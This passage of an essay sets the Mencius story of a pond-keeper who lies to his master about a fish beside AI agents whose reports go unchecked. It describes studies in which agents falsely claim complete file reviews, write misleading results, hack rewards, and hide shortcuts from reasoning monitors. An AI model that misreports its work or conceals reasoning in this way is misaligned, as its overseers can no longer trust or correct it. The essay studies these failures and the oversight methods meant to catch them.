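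Zijian was a disciple of Confucius, who calls him a gentleman in *Analects* 5.3. *Master Lü's Spring and Autumn Annals*, a compendium of the third century BC, has a story about him that is almost the reverse of Zichan's. A visitor goes to Shanfu in disguise and sees a man fishing at night who throws back what he catches. The man explains that Zijian does not want people to take the small ones. Like the pond-keeper, he is alone with a fish he could keep, but he lets it go. The story is a lovely picture of government by trust, but the visitor had to go and look to learn that the trust was deserved.

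Wang Anshi, the eleventh-century reforming statesman, took up the saying in his essay "San bu qi" (三不欺), or "Three Kinds of Non-Deception". Earlier writers had ranked the three governors, with virtue first, then scrutiny, then punishment. Wang replies that none of these is enough alone. No ruler was more virtuous than Yao, yet a wicked minister recommended another wicked man to his face. Punishment alone produces people who, as Confucius said, keep out of trouble but have no sense of shame. Wang cites the fish to show that scrutiny also falls short. Zichan was said to be the man nobody could deceive, yet his own pond-keeper cooked the fish and lied to him about it. Wang concludes that a sage uses all three together.

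Mencius's story of the fish is a good counterexample to the proverb, but it doesn't show that scrutiny fails, as Wang needs it to, because Zichan did not scrutinise anything. It shows that a man with a reputation for shrewdness can be deceived when he doesn't check. Wang's stronger point is that scrutiny cannot reach everything, and the numbers above support this. If a check reveals only one theft in twenty, Zichan has to rely either on enormous penalties or on a keeper who would rather not steal.

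Such a keeper is hard to get, and Wang did not expect to get one by personal kindness. In another essay, translated in *Human nature and governance* (Qiao, 2021), he compares lesser rulers to kindhearted people (惠人, the term Confucius used for Zichan) who give clothes to the cold and food to the hungry, and says their kindness cannot reach far. Qiao describes how Wang, once in power, urged the emperor to reward obedient officials generously with rank and salary, while building a public custom of honesty and shame so that the officials would not become openly greedy. Wang thought ritual rules worked against people's natural inclinations, much as a bridle and whip make a horse fit to drive. Zijian's fisherman and a well-trained official of Wang's might both put the fish back, but the fisherman did it because he cared what Zijian wanted.

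For a single fish, Zichan was probably right not to check. By trusting the keeper, he lost a fish and was mocked, but checking would have meant walking to the pond and showing an apparently loyal servant that his master doubted him. The stronger reason to check was to protect the other fish. A keeper who eats one and hears his master cheer at the false report learns that he can easily take another, and so does anyone who hears him boast. Occasional checks at the pond, announced in advance and applied to every keeper, would have discouraged further theft. Confucius could hardly have objected to them, because they accused nobody in particular.

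## How well does the story fit AI agents whose reports cannot be checked?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, opening files and running programs, and then writes a message about what it did. Whoever set the task is often in Zichan's position, with a cheerful report of work they did not see. Nobody seems to have made this comparison in print, at least in English. The closest thing is *Alignment is aiming at the wrong target*, an essay about the Ming dynasty Confucian Wang Yangming and his idea of innate moral knowing (*liangzhi* 良知). It argues that AI developers attach moral judgment to their models from outside and should aim to give them an inner capacity for it, so it is more about a model's conscience than its reports. Because there is no established reading to follow, the comparison depends on what agents have actually done.

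### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu first stated the modern problem in full in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose footage looks good to its owners. Some actions would tamper with a camera so that it kept showing the diamond after a thief had taken it. To forecast that footage accurately, the predictor may well have to represent the tampering. The system would then contain this information (hence "latent knowledge") while everyone watching the screen believed the diamond was safe.

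An obvious remedy is to train a second part, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People supply the answers in cases simple enough for them to judge, and training rewards the reporter for matching them. But two very different reporters would match those answers perfectly. A "direct translator" puts into words what the predictor has represented. A "human simulator", as *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains, takes only the observations from the predictor, in this case the footage, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

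The direct translator reports the truth, and the simulator reports what a human would believe. In training, the two always match because people use only questions they can answer, so neither reporter makes a mistake. When a thief hacks the camera, the diamond is gone but a human would believe it is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares this world with one where the diamond really is safe. The footage is identical, so the simulator gives the same answer in both. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* concludes that training gives the model no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling the questioner what he already thinks is true. If a hacked camera fools the trainers even once and they record "safe", training marks the direct translator wrong and the simulator right.

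The pond-keeper behaves like a human simulator. He knew where the fish was, but he gave the answer Zichan would have reached by imagining an ordinary release. Zichan didn't check the report, but he could have gone to look. In the vault, people can look only through the camera, so the diamond's safety is much closer to uncheckable. The king of Chu's parade of chariots in the *Han Feizi* is a better ancient parallel for the vault than the fish is.

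### What agents have reported

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 often made up actions it had taken and defended the inventions when users questioned them. For example, it claimed to have run code on a laptop. For anyone who knows what o3 is, this is far less plausible than the report that Zichan's fish swam away, because language models do not own laptops. On Zhu Xi's reading of the maxim, reason excludes the claim, so a gentleman should have been hard to trap with it.

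More recent false reports are much more plausible. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the ordinary office job of reviewing a set of files and reporting on them. The job had five versions, including a security audit and a planning brief for a software team. Each model could take in all the files at once. The researchers didn't break the tools or press the agents to cheat, and they asked the agents in the prompt to explain what their review had covered. They then compared the agents' final messages and saved reports with the log of everything the agents had opened. They counted a file as "touched" if a single line unique to it had reached the model, which is a very generous standard.

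In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It admitted this in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in the other 409. Even if the agent had claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where it did touch every file, the claim would have been true less than half the time (366 out of 775). An overseer who read no messages could have put the chance of a complete review at 32%, so the claim was only weak evidence of one.

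The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 mostly misled by omission, leaving the gap out of its report in 54 of 100 runs and making an explicit false claim in only 8. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 runs, admitted the gap in 25, and never simply omitted it. Claude Fable 5 touched every file in 47 runs, more than any other model, but still made 39 false claims, so doing more of the work did not guarantee an honest account of the rest. The false claims also hid real failures, since agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

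An agent can also mislead without stating anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method for training language models. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

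Both write-ups suggested otherwise. The two models had rerun nearly identical training several times so that random variation would eventually produce a flattering score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods in impressive detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they built on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". The pond-keeper, by contrast, had to lie outright, because no selection of true facts about the cooked fish would have pleased Zichan.

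In all of these cases, researchers could check the agent's report, usually against a log of its actions. This limitation is unavoidable, since nobody can count the false reports that no check exposes. The cases are therefore mostly evidence about reports that had not been checked, rather than reports that could not be. They don't directly measure how agents behave when even the logs would look the same whether the report was true or false, as in the vault.

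### Fining the boast

Mencius's listeners learn what happened partly because the pond-keeper goes out and boasts about it. Similarly, in Epoch's test, Fable 5 described its reruns in its working transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model partway through training), though the write-up nearly left this out.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised bad behaviour in the written reasoning (figures quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the course of training, words associated with "reward hacking" (taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing what the task intended) fell by 61%, while signs of such shortcuts in the solutions themselves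 rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all shortcuts, so they understate the increase in silent ones if shortcuts also became more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The silent ones would rise from 11 to 46, while the ones the model mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80.

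If Zichan had heard about the boast and begun fining keepers for boasting, they would have kept eating fish and stopped talking about it, and he would have lost the only way the truth came out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) draws the same lesson, using the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The keeper boasted after he had eaten the fish because he wanted credit for being clever, whereas a model writes its reasoning while it is still working, usually because writing the steps down helps it do the task. An overseer can therefore sometimes read about a shortcut before the final report arrives. But the reasoning is less complete than the boast, since about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned even at the start of Google's run. It can also be harder to interpret. The keeper made clear what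 he had done and why, but Owen and Bye could not tell how far the reruns reflected deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

### A thousand pond-keepers

Zichan is delighted only after he hears the report, so his delight can't affect it. In AI training, the overseer's approval of one report helps shape the next, and the story has nothing like this.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to get high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a model more correct or only more convincing. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes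 per program. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on how the researchers built the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programs. Correctness barely improved. With a reward based on general user preferences, the evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it. The model learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for its answers. In programming, where it was rewarded for passing two simple tests, it learned to write programs that were partly wrong and harder to read but passed every test the evaluators thought of.

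Suppose Zichan had a thousand pond-keepers. After each delivery, he would keep the ones whose reports pleased him most and have them train the next thousand. Within a few rounds the reports would be excellent, describing fish that were cramped at first, then recovered and swam away. None of the keepers would need to have planned a deception, and some might never have realized that a report should describe what actually happened to the fish.

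These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since Wen and colleagues used small models far weaker than today's agents. But the concern remains. Smyth and colleagues cite later work suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe a grader rewards, sometimes making them less honest. They also cite a survey of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. The survey counted episodes of misbehaviour, not reports, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents misreport overall.

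### Other places where the comparison breaks down

The pond-keeper knew his report was false, and he gained a meal by lying. An agent that claims to have read forty files when it opened thirty may have lost count, or it may have produced the sentence that usually ends a review. Smyth and colleagues sensibly define overclaiming without reference to intent, as a report of work that the agent's own record contradicts. An agent can also accept a false report, as Zichan did, and then give one itself, as the keeper did. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents) "without verifying them". Punishing deliberate deception would not fix that, but making the main agent check its helpers' work might.

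The story also makes checking look harder than it often is. There was only one fish, and once the keeper had eaten it, nobody could repeat the event. Software can record every file an agent opens, and researchers can repeat a task from the same starting point, as Smyth and colleagues did twenty times for nearly every combination of model and scenario. But a log showing that a line reached the model doesn't establish that the model used it.

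Checking finished work, where it is available, is also becoming easier. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI models find errors in economic studies of government policy. In July 2026 one model caught 99% of the errors in a test set of papers with one error each. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had caught around 30%. A good checker must also avoid false alarms, and an overseer has to decide how far to trust the checker's own report. Still, an overseer with an AI checker can have far more work inspected, and faster, than Zichan could.

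Shun's case is the hardest part of the chapter to apply to AI agents. Mencius excused him, and the Duke of Zhou, because a brother ought not to expect treachery from a brother. An overseer has no such tie to a coding agent. Confucius's advice not to presume deceit is also much less relevant, since routine checks are unlikely to hurt an agent's feelings or damage a friendship. (If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, that could change.) False accusations still do harm, because a developer who penalises a truthful report after a faulty check trains the model to give a different report next time, much as the mislabelled diamond does.

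### Confession, inspection and proof

One response is to give the agent an incentive to own up. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method that trains a model to write a separate confession after its main answer, reporting when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not lower the reward for the answer. In Zichan's case, this would mean rewarding the keeper for a truthful account and promising not to make him pay for the fish.

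*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of this work, gives figures from five tests for hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. The model hallucinated and admitted it 39.2% of the time and hallucinated without admitting it 2.9% of the time, so it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. But 11% of the time it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened, so a little over a fifth of its confessions were false. These reports are far more informative than the pond-keeper's story, which an honest man and a thief would tell equally often, but they still rest on the model's word and so are not a check in the strict sense. Models also cannot confess to faults they do not know about, so confession would not catch the error of an agent that has honestly lost count of its files.

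Another response is to bypass the report and read the model's internal activity, as Christiano and colleagues hoped a direct translator would do. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

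A translation can itself be a plausible report. Researchers can only check a translator's accuracy on cases where they already know the truth, and it may not be accurate on other cases. Wen and colleagues, for example, tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

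The remaining response is to ask for work that comes with its own proof. For software, this is a mathematical proof that the program has some property, such as never crashing in a particular way. A computer can check such a proof line by line, so it doesn't matter whether the author is honest or even understands what it has written. Such proofs have traditionally taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. An agent that wrote the proof along with the program could reduce that effort.

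With proofs, the overseer's difficulty is specifying what to ask for, rather than checking the report. A proof establishes only the property that somebody wrote down, so a proof that a fish is in the pond would not show that it is alive. Similarly, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size would not show what happens with larger inputs, or whether the program does anything useful. Many of the tasks people give to agents have no precise statement to prove. A log can show that an agent opened all forty files, but nobody knows how to state as a theorem that it read them carefully.
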